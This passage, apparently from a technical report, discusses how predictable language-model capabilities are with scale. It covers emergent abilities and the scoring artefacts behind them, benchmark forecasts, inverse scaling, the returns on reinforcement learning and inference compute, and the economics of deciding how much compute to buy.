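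### Skills that seemed to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases where benchmark scores apparently did not improve smoothly with scale. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The score stays near chance over a wide range of compute and then climbs well above it. A Google Research blog post about the same work, *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, gives the example of GPT-3 models adding multi-digit numbers. Their accuracy was about random from 100 million to 13 billion parameters and then jumped.

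The table shows roughly where some of these abilities appeared.

| Task | Models | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
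| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

The last row shows how a flat curve can mislead a developer. GPT-3's largest model did no better than chance on this task when given one example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and they suggested training a model of the same size with a different design. Google later trained PaLM, which kept the same general design, and its largest version did the task after training with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

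Some techniques also help only above a certain scale. Wei and colleagues report that fine-tuning on written instructions made models worse when they were trained with 7 × 10²¹ FLOP or less, and helped only at around 10²³ FLOP. A laboratory that tested the technique only on small pilot models would have rejected it. They also caution that the threshold for a given ability is not fixed, and that better data might lower it.

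The flat stretch, where benchmark scores barely change as models grow, is worrying for forecasters. If scores in small models contain no information about scores in large ones, a smooth loss curve doesn't help much, and a laboratory can't know what capabilities it will get for its spending.

### What all-or-nothing scoring does to a smooth curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer counts only if all T tokens are right. If the errors are independent, the model scores p^T. For an answer of ten tokens:

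| Accuracy per token | Tokens right out of ten, on average | Answers fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

When per-token accuracy rises from 80 to 99 percent, the model gets fewer than two more tokens right per answer, but its score goes from poor to nearly perfect. Small error rates matter even more on longer tasks. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* gives the example of a task with 1,000 steps that must all succeed. At 99.9 percent reliability per step, the whole task succeeds 36.8 percent of the time, and at 99.99 percent, about 90 percent of the time.

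In the first row, a model that gets half its tokens right has an expected score of 0.1 percent, so on a 100-question test it will score exactly zero about nine times out of ten. A chart would then show it with no ability, although it has made a good deal of progress.

The calculation also shows how to recover the scaling law. The loss per token, L, is the negative logarithm of p, so the negative logarithm of the score is T × L, which follows a power law if L does. A researcher who plots that quantity on logarithmic axes, and asks enough questions to measure very low scores, should see a straight line where the ordinary chart shows a jump.

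Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The sudden improvement disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. When they kept the strict scoring and generated more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. They also reviewed the reported cases of sudden improvement on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 percent of those cases used one of two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models showed a jump under the second rule, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

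Schaeffer and colleagues even created apparent jumps by changing how they scored small image-compression networks. The networks improved smoothly by average error, but seemed to acquire the skill abruptly when only images with error below a cutoff counted. Chance may also account for some of the published cases. BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 families of models, or nearly 90,000 combinations, and some of those will look like jumps by luck.

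### What the reply leaves unexplained

The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. If a model fails at addition because it can't carry a digit, its errors share a cause, and learning to carry could fix them together. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities are artefacts, not that language models can't have them. They couldn't test the largest models with reported jumps, including PaLM and Gopher, because those models were private. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists think the work doesn't fully dispel the idea of emergence.

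A smoother measure also doesn't help a buyer much. Someone who needs a correct invoice total gains nothing when the model gets four digits right instead of three. The all-or-nothing score is the right one for this buyer, and the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying skill improved gradually. The smoother measure mainly helps forecasters, as a sign that the jump is coming.

Researchers dispute whether the sign always appears. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved in small models while their scores stayed flat. The scoring argument predicts this, but the improvement didn't show at what scale the scores would start to rise. The evidence from multiple-choice tests is harder to reconcile with the reply. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance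 during training on MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of multiple-choice questions. It measured accuracy, the probability each model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score. All three began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain point. This contradicts the LaMDA result, though on different tasks. It also suggests that some of the flat stretch is real, and that a forecaster can locate its end only after some model has passed it.

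Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast for another reason, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues identified in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A model answers correctly only if it gives the right option more probability than each of the wrong ones. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 0.30 to 0.40 but raises that of a tempting wrong option from 0.25 to 0.45. Its loss on the right answer is lower, but it now gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore also requires knowing how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale, which a scaling law for the loss on the right answer doesn't provide.

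Benchmark scores also depend on chance in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models independently on addition and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one high and one low, depending on the random seed. With one run per size, which is all anyone can afford at large scale, the curve might look smooth or show a jump depending on which cluster each run landed in. A forecast for such a skill is therefore best stated as the probability that the large model will have it.

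I think scoring explains most of the early reports, but not all of the behaviour.

 The forecasts that follow show how much of it researchers could anticipate.

### Forecasts of scores before the large run

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known attempt, a forecast of coding ability that accompanied the forecast of GPT-4's loss. OpenAI measured how often smaller models, with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, solved each problem in HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. It then fitted a power law to the average negative logarithm of the pass rate, the quantity that stays regular in the arithmetic above, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. The company published the plot for the third-easiest of six groups of problems, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its forecasts for the other groups were almost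 as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest.

OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of its forecast because the method needs every model in the fit to solve each problem at least once. Those are the problems where a sudden new ability would show up. OpenAI supposes that the same law holds for them but couldn't check. It also notes that performance on an individual problem may occasionally get worse with scale, so the regularity applies to groups of problems.

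In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested a similar formula on the Pythia models, using 128 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They fitted the formula to the models trained with less compute and forecast the pass rate of the one trained with the most, about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The forecasts were reliable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. Even then, the typical error was about 10 percent of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a model that solves 13 percent of problems, an error of that size would give a forecast of about 11 or 16 percent.

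Their fit also has a floor of about 2 at one attempt per problem. Taken literally, this means that no amount of compute would let a Pythia model solve more than about 14 percent of the problems on the first try. GPT-4 solved 92 percent. The two results don't conflict, because OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's training problems in GPT-4's pretraining text and had the model write out its reasoning. But they show that the Pythia ceiling isn't a limit on language models in general.

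Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found a steadier signal in the probability that each model gave to a correct written solution, which can be measured even for models that never produce one. The fitted relation between this probability and the pass rate stayed almost the same when they used only models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. But the final forecasts were no more accurate than the others, and forecasting the pass rate of a model that doesn't exist yet requires forecasting this probability first.

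Ruan and colleagues used about 100 public models instead of training their own. They found that three underlying measures explained about 97 percent of the variation in scores on their standard benchmarks, and they used these measures to predict scores on harder tests. With so many models, the gaps between sizes were small, and several abilities thought to emerge suddenly followed a smooth S-curve. They could predict this curve from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, a model that carries out tasks in several steps.

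This is good evidence that difficult skills are linked to simple ones. But the method predicts a model's score on hard benchmarks from its scores on easy ones, which a model that hasn't been trained yet doesn't have. To forecast that model's results, a laboratory would first have to estimate its easy scores by extrapolating from the scores and training compute of its own earlier models in the same family, and there are usually a handful of these.

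In the 2025 study, Lourie and colleagues checked how many tasks such methods would work for, using 46 tasks from earlier work on predicting scores from loss. Only 18 of them, or 39 percent, improved along a simple line after a standard transformation of the loss. The other 28 got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy, or improved in a sudden burst. Since a sudden burst is still an improvement, the result doesn't mean that 61 percent of skills fail to benefit from scale.

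The same task could also change type from one study to another. CommonsenseQA changed direction in one set of experiments but followed a clean law in another that used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a yes-or-no question set, showed no trend in the second set of experiments because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from the measurements, and Lourie and colleagues say better techniques might remove it. Until then, they advise checking that a law exists for each task before relying on it.

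Hu and colleagues went further and concluded that no single formula fits all tasks. They trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 published training runs to predict how scores on 66 tasks would develop. Its inputs are the scores from the first fifth of a run and the language model's probabilities on 256,000 individual tokens. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the logistic formula, even though they gave the formula the true future loss. The table shows the average error on four tasks, in percentage points.

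| Task | Always guessing the task's average | Logistic formula | Network without loss data | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.59 | 4.01 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 5.29 | 3.20 | 1.57 | 1.41 |
| MMLU | 3.87 | 3.57 | 2.11 | 2.02 |
| BoolQ | 7.03 | 6.47 | 5.69 | 5.28 |

On MMLU, the logistic formula did hardly better than guessing the average score even with a perfect forecast of the loss, so all of its error came from converting loss to score. The network did well without any loss data, so much of its advantage comes from having seen the early scores. A laboratory would have to pay for a fifth of a large run to get those scores, which limits the network's use in deciding whether to start one. The network could help to decide whether to stop a run or which of several to continue, and it put competing runs in the right order 76.6 percent of the time.

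### When more training gives a worse score

Scores on some tasks fall as models grow. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, collected eleven tasks where this happens. One of them, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a person was right to take a bet, given the odds. In the examples that come with the question, good bets always win and bad bets always lose, but in the question itself a bad bet has won or a good one has lost. Larger models more readily picked up the misleading pattern of judging a bet by its result, which gives the wrong answer.

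OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the downward trend on Hindsight Neglect. Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2023), ran all eleven tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of the contest's largest model. Scores fell and then rose on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and were still falling on four. A forecast from the contest's models would therefore have had the wrong direction for seven of the eleven tasks. The other four might also turn upward at a larger scale, but a forecaster can't tell from the falling part of a curve whether they will.

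More pretraining can also worsen the fine-tuned model that people actually use. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, for instance to teach a model to follow instructions. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, that were saved at different points in pretraining and then fine-tuned in the same way. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 percent worse at following instructions, and about 2 percent worse on science questions, than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It was no better than a version with half as much pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model had improved steadily as pretraining continued.

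To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models and added the same amount of random noise to the parameters of each. The noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning had a similar effect, since it also changes the parameters. The gains from extra pretraining outweigh the growing damage only up to a point. Gentler fine-tuning delays that point, but the model then learns less.

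OLMo-1B had about 3,000 tokens per parameter, 150 times the Chinchilla ratio, so few developers would get near this limit with a large model. Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model with up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. The effect matters more when developers choose a small model because it is cheap to run and train it on a great deal of text. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, had almost 1,900 per parameter. The section on dividing a budget treats extra text as a pure gain for such models because its calculations stop at the pretraining loss.

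### Averages, single tests and dates

An average across benchmarks can rise gradually while the score on a single test jumps. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the combined score from the first section, has been rising by about 14 points a year. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent when it came out in March 2026, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup in September.

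The two figures are in different units, but their shapes differ as the S-curve would suggest. Each test in an average has a flat start, a steep rise and a ceiling, but the tests reach these stages at different times, so some are saturating while others are just starting to improve. A single test rises steeply only once. Scores on new tests are especially likely to jump, because the designers choose problems that current models fail, so those models start on the flat part of the curve. An average therefore supports a forecast of general progress, but not a promise that the next model will do a particular job.

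Both series track scores by date, so neither is a scaling law. As the first section noted, scores also rise over time for reasons besides compute. The software around the model can make a large difference on its own. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, it also scored 99.9 percent, with the same training compute, in a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

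Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. They collected scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and estimated the score that the best models reach at each level of pretraining compute. They then fitted this boundary to older models and checked it against newer ones. The boundary held on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of models it covered differed from the expected share by less than 2 percent. In mathematics it kept moving up, so models with the same pretraining compute scored higher in later years.

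A forecaster who ignores this can overestimate the return on compute. Suppose that ten times the compute adds 6 points to a score if the recipe stays the same, that better recipes add another 6 points a year, and that developers increase compute tenfold every two years. Over two years the score rises by 18 points, 6 from compute and 12 from recipes. A plot of the new models' scores against compute would show a gain of 18 points for every tenfold increase, perhaps along a quite straight line. But a laboratory that used ten times the compute with its old recipe would gain only 6 points.

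## Returns on reinforcement learning and inference compute

The scaling laws in the earlier sections describe pretraining, but laboratories now also use compute for reinforcement learning and inference. In reinforcement learning, a later phase of training, a model attempts problems and an algorithm rewards it for correct answers. Laboratories can increase inference compute by letting the model reason for longer or try the same question many times. More compute for either use raises scores on difficult tests, but the gains are harder to predict than for pretraining because the curves are newer and most of them cover a much narrower range.

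### Why validation loss is no help

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same problem and a program checks each one, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution. A widely used method called GRPO then gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its own reward minus the average reward of the group:

advantage = r − (average of r over all attempts at that problem)

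Reinforcement learning raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on how much data AI models need, describes this as a way of producing training data, since the model uses compute to generate attempts and a checker identifies the good ones. It also points out that the model must already have some chance of answering correctly.

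If every attempt at a problem fails, or every attempt succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 16 attempts per problem in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, all 16 fail 85 percent of the time. At 50 percent, all 16 give the same result only about once in 33,000 problems, and at 99 percent, all 16 succeed 85 percent of the time. Learning should therefore be slow when the model nearly always fails, fast when about half its attempts succeed, and slow again when it nearly always succeeds, which is one reason to expect an S-shaped curve.

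Validation loss doesn't measure the return on reinforcement learning compute, because it needs a fixed text for the model to predict, and in reinforcement learning the model writes the text itself. The quantity that the algorithm optimises can't replace it, because the advantages in each group add up to zero whether the model solves one problem in ten or nine in ten. Validation loss doesn't measure the return on inference compute either, because longer reasoning doesn't change the parameters and so leaves the loss the same.

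For reinforcement learning, researchers replace loss with the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training. A pass rate cannot exceed 100 percent, and it depends on which problems the researchers chose. In pretraining, the irregularities of benchmark scores affect only the second step of a forecast, from loss to score, but in reinforcement learning they affect the first step, from compute to pass rate.

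### OpenAI's plots and Ord's argument

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which introduced the reasoning model o1 in September 2024, reported that the model improved consistently with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. Two plots showed accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, against the compute used for each, on a logarithmic axis that OpenAI left unnumbered.

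In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord read each plot as covering about a 100-fold range of compute. The points lie close to straight lines, which he took to be the middle of longer S-curves. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, and he found a similar rise for other reasoning models and tests. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy only from about 33 to 66 percent. Since that slope is about half as steep, he concluded that going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

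The figure of 10,000 depends on how one reads the plot. A straight line through 33 and 66 percent gives about 4,300 times, while an S-curve (a straight line in the logarithm of the odds of success) gives about 11,000. Ord also uses a later OpenAI plot for o1 and its successor o3, in which accuracy rose from about 26 to 88 percent over four powers of ten. For that plot, the straight line gives about 7,400 and the S-curve about 4,500. So 10,000 is near the top of the plausible range, but the gap between the two kinds of compute is large on any reading.

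Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much compute as the one before. He cites a 2021 study by Jones and an estimate by Epoch AI, which both imply that matching one such step takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as inference does, matching the step would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. The lowest reading of the o1 plot reduces this to about 300,000 times, which is still infeasible.

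Reinforcement learning nevertheless looked like a good investment at first, because it started from almost no compute. The table shows how total training compute changes with each tenfold increase in the reinforcement learning part. By Ord's rates, each of these increases brings about the same gain as letting the model reason for three times as long.

| Reinforcement learning (multiples of pretraining compute) | Total training compute | Increase from the row above |
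|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, published a chart in July 2025 suggesting that Grok 4 had reached the third row. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and that one more tenfold increase would be the end of cheap gains. A millionfold increase on Grok 4's training would mean replacing each of its 200,000 chips with five data centres the size of the one that trained it.

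Ord attributes the poor returns partly to how little the model learns from each attempt. In pretraining it learns from every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it gets a single right-or-wrong signal for a whole attempt, which in Khatri and colleagues' standard setup could be about 14,000 tokens long. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

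### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that adding inference compute often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer. But it objects that the scaling data are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become considerably more efficient since o1 and o3. The first objection is fair, because the slope comes from one company's plots of one type of mathematics exam.

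The second objection is weaker than it might seem. Khatri and colleagues found several changes that got more out of the same compute, so efficiency has clearly improved. But a recipe that needs a tenth of the compute shifts the line left without making it steeper. It would remove one of the six powers of ten in Ord's estimate, so a laboratory would need several such improvements in a row to change his conclusion.

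The slope may partly reflect longer answers. Reasoning tends to lengthen as reinforcement learning goes on, so later steps take more compute than earlier ones. If the length grew in proportion to the number of steps, total compute would grow with the square of that number, and 100 times the compute would allow only 10 times the steps. That alone would halve the slope when results are plotted against compute rather than steps. A laboratory that kept answers short might get better returns. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes training with a penalty on thinking time. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, before lengthening its answers again and improving further.

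Epoch AI's strongest point is that reinforcement learning can make a model capable of tasks that it could not do before with any amount of inference compute. For those tasks, there is no exchange rate between reinforcement learning and inference compute. Researchers disagree about how common such tasks are. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models (the same models before that training) when both get only a few attempts, but the base models often catch up when they get many. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly makes models reliable at tasks they could already do occasionally.

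*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. After training on mathematics, the models usually solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024. On BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved, training raised a Qwen model's success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on the first attempt and from 34 to 51 percent within 1,024. The paper shows that reinforcement learning could produce either pattern just by changing how often a model uses strategies it already has. A higher score after 1,024 attempts is therefore not proof of a new ability, although the difference may not matter to a buyer who cannot afford that many attempts.

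### Training once or paying for every answer

The best balance between training and inference compute, like the best model size, depends on how many answers the model will give. According to Ord, moving from a base model to o1 raised the cost of training by about 1 percent, but most of the improvement came from reasoning for about 30 times as long, which made each answer about 30 times as expensive.

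A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 5,000 tokens per answer uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If the laboratory has already used 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, roughly what Ord gives for the pretraining of leading models in 2025, a tenfold increase would add 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By Ord's rates, the laboratory could get the same improvement by letting the model reason about 3.2 times as long, which would add 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to every answer. The extra training would use less total compute than the longer reasoning once the model had given about 42 billion answers. A product with 100 million users who each ask five questions a day would reach that number in under three months. For the next tenfold increase, the model would have to give ten times as many answers, which would take more than two years at that rate, and by then the laboratory would probably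 have replaced it.

If the two straight lines held everywhere, the cheapest way to reach a given score would be to spend on each kind of compute in proportion to its slope. Inference has twice the slope of reinforcement learning, so all the answers a model ever gives should use about twice as much compute as its reinforcement learning. Ord's figures imply that pretraining has three times the slope of reinforcement learning, so a quarter of training compute should go to reinforcement learning at any budget. These ratios are a rough guide at best, since the slopes come from very few measurements and the calculation treats the three gains as independent.

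Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found that the returns on pretraining and reinforcement learning are not independent. They pretrained small language models on human chess games, trained them briefly on worked examples, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For each total compute budget, they looked for the best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning grew from 5 percent at small budgets to 32 percent at large ones, because a weak starting model gained little from reinforcement learning. The best share also depended on how they measured success. When the model had 16 attempts at each puzzle instead of one, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

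Repeated attempts have limits of their own. If a model has probability p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 16 attempts give it a 56 percent chance of solving the problem at least once. But the chance of success per attempt varies a great deal between problems. In Cheng and colleagues' BoxNet test, the base model's average success rate was 3.8 percent. If every problem had been equally hard, 1,024 attempts would have solved practically all of them, but they solved only 34 percent. For the other two thirds, the model's chance of success was close to zero. Repeated attempts also help only if there is a way to identify the right answer, such as running the code.

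The cost of running a benchmark is the number of questions times the tokens per answer times the price per token, so a test that cost $100 with short answers costs $3,000 if the answers are 30 times as long. Scores on the steep part of the curve rise by about 30 points for each tenfold increase in inference compute, so a laboratory seeking the highest score pays ten times as much for each such gain. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls rapidly over time, which makes the burden less persistent than Ord suggests. Last year's best score can get cheaper to match while this year's, on harder questions with longer answers, gets more expensive to reach. Forecasters of the return on inference compute therefore have to specify which of these costs they mean. Parallel attempts, which Meta uses to spend more reasoning on hard problems, shorten the wait for an answer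 but don't reduce the compute.

### Where the curve levels off

Ord's rates come from straight lines, which cannot continue past 100 percent. Khatri and colleagues measured how the lines bend, in a study that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour. For most runs they used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, from which they held back 1,000 to measure the pass rate. They fitted this formula:

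R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In their largest run B was about 1.7, which gives these values:

| Compute (multiples of C_mid) | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
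| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 10 | 98% |

Under the formula, going from 10 to 90 percent of the gain takes only about 13 times the compute. Accuracy in OpenAI's plots kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, probably because the formula describes one model, one set of problems and one recipe, while OpenAI could have changed all of them between o1 and o3. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one setup by storing the numbers in the model's final layer at higher precision. Letting the model write 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it, as did using more problems per training step and starting from a larger model. The larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

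Runs with longer answers or larger batches of problems started behind and overtook later, so a laboratory that compared recipes using short runs would have picked the wrong one. This is worse than the problem with poorly tuned pilots in pretraining, because even well-tuned short runs can mislead. Khatri and colleagues instead fit a curve partway through each run and compare the predicted ceilings. Each of these comparison runs took 16,000 GPU-hours, about a sixth as many as the largest run.

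The training recipe also has to remain stable as compute grows. In one study, the starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the answers were hitting the length limit. Many common recipes level off early or get worse with more compute, so non-monotonic curves are much more common here than in pretraining on plentiful text. Meta also calls large-scale reinforcement learning notoriously prone to instability, but says its new system gives smooth, predictable gains, with the pass rate on training problems rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Meta is describing its own product, and counting steps would hide any growth in the compute per step.

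### How far ahead a laboratory can forecast

Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and used it to forecast the next 50,000. It predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off at about 0.65. A power law of the kind used for pretraining, fitted to the same points, predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74 but left the S-curve's at 0.645. Repeating a smaller run three times changed the fitted ceiling by at most 0.015 either way.

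This is an accurate forecast, but it covers a short distance. The table compares it with the pretraining forecasts from earlier sections.

| Forecast | Measure | Compute forecast, in multiples of the largest amount fitted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Loss | at least 10,000 |
| Uslu and colleagues | Loss | 113 |
| Khatri and colleagues, larger model | Pass rate | 2.8 |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8-billion model | Pass rate | 2 |
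| Cheng and colleagues | Pass rate | just under 2 |

The reinforcement learning forecasts also extrapolate from the first part of the run being forecast, so a laboratory can forecast the return on the second half only after paying for the first. The pretraining forecasts came from separate runs that used a small fraction of the compute.

Extending a run by even a factor of two can be enough to expose a wrong formula. Cheng and colleagues took two runs that started from the same model and differed only in their training problems. They fitted both an S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued the runs to step 350. Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas were often almost impossible to tell apart. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on mathematics and code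 levelled off as the S-curve predicted. The early data hardly constrain the ceiling, as with the floor in pretraining. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average score, but less so for coding and planning tests, where the training had less direct effect.

Shen and colleagues offer a possible way to forecast the returns on reinforcement learning before it begins. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, with chess models of up to a billion parameters, pretraining loss predicted how many puzzles a model would solve after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning also grew steadily with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. A billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern on mathematics across versions pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. If this holds for much larger models,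 a laboratory could use its scaling law for loss, which it can extend a long way, to estimate the early returns on reinforcement learning. It still could not estimate where those returns would level off, because the study fitted a straight line to runs that mostly stopped before that point.

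## What a predictable curve is worth to someone deciding how much to spend

A laboratory that can forecast the loss of its next training run still has to decide whether to pay for the run. To decide, it needs to know what a lower loss is worth and what a wrong forecast would cost. Economists have long studied both problems, mostly for factories and oil fields.

### When the next reduction in loss stops paying

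A developer should keep adding compute as long as the next small reduction in loss is worth more than it costs. For a run with a well-divided budget, the reducible loss R falls with compute C as

R = K / C^a

where K is a constant and a is about 0.18, the exponent from the section on dividing a budget. Let v be the value in dollars of lowering the loss by one unit, and p the price of one FLOP. One more FLOP lowers the loss by aK/C^(1+a), so it is worth v times that amount and costs p. Spending should stop where the two are equal, which gives

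v = (p / aK) × C^(1+a)

If C is ten times larger and compute prices stay the same, v has to be 10^1.18 times larger, or about 15 times. A factor of ten comes from cost, because raising compute by 1 percent now takes ten times as many dollars. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from the curve, because the loss reduction from that 1 percent is now a third smaller.

The table applies the rule to the Chinchilla formula with Epoch AI's constants. It prices compute using the method in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which converts FLOP into dollars for a common Nvidia chip. At $2 per chip-hour and 25 percent of the chip's peak speed, both within the paper's ranges, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

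| Compute (FLOP) | Cost of the run | Loss | Cost of the next 0.001 of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ | $1.3 million | 1.973 | $48,000 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | $13 million | 1.921 | $730,000 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | $135 million | 1.886 | $11 million |
| 6 × 10²⁶ | $1.3 billion | 1.863 | $170 million |

A developer who values a thousandth of loss at $11 million should stop at the third row. If that value doubles, the best amount of compute rises by only 80 percent. If the price of compute halves, the developer should also buy about 80 percent more, so its budget falls by about 10 percent. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, the factor of 15 becomes 11. Since the exponent is always positive, the value of a unit of loss must grow by a larger factor than the spending it justifies.

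The curve predicts how much a lower loss costs, but not v, the value of that reduction. Cutting the loss by 0.001 raises the typical probability of the correct token by a relative 0.1%, which means nothing to a customer. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion between August and December 2025, while GPT-5 was its flagship, and spent about $4 billion on inference compute. Even exact accounts would not reveal v, because calculating it requires knowing how much less OpenAI would have earned with a slightly worse model.

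The rule also assumes that value rises smoothly as loss falls. In the invented multiple-choice test from the section on benchmark scores, suppose customers will pay only for a model that scores at least 60 percent, which takes nearly 1,000 petaflop-days. Up to that point an extra FLOP brings in no revenue, so a developer who followed the rule would never start, even if the whole project were very profitable. The developer has to compare total cost with total value instead.

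### A model that supplies the value

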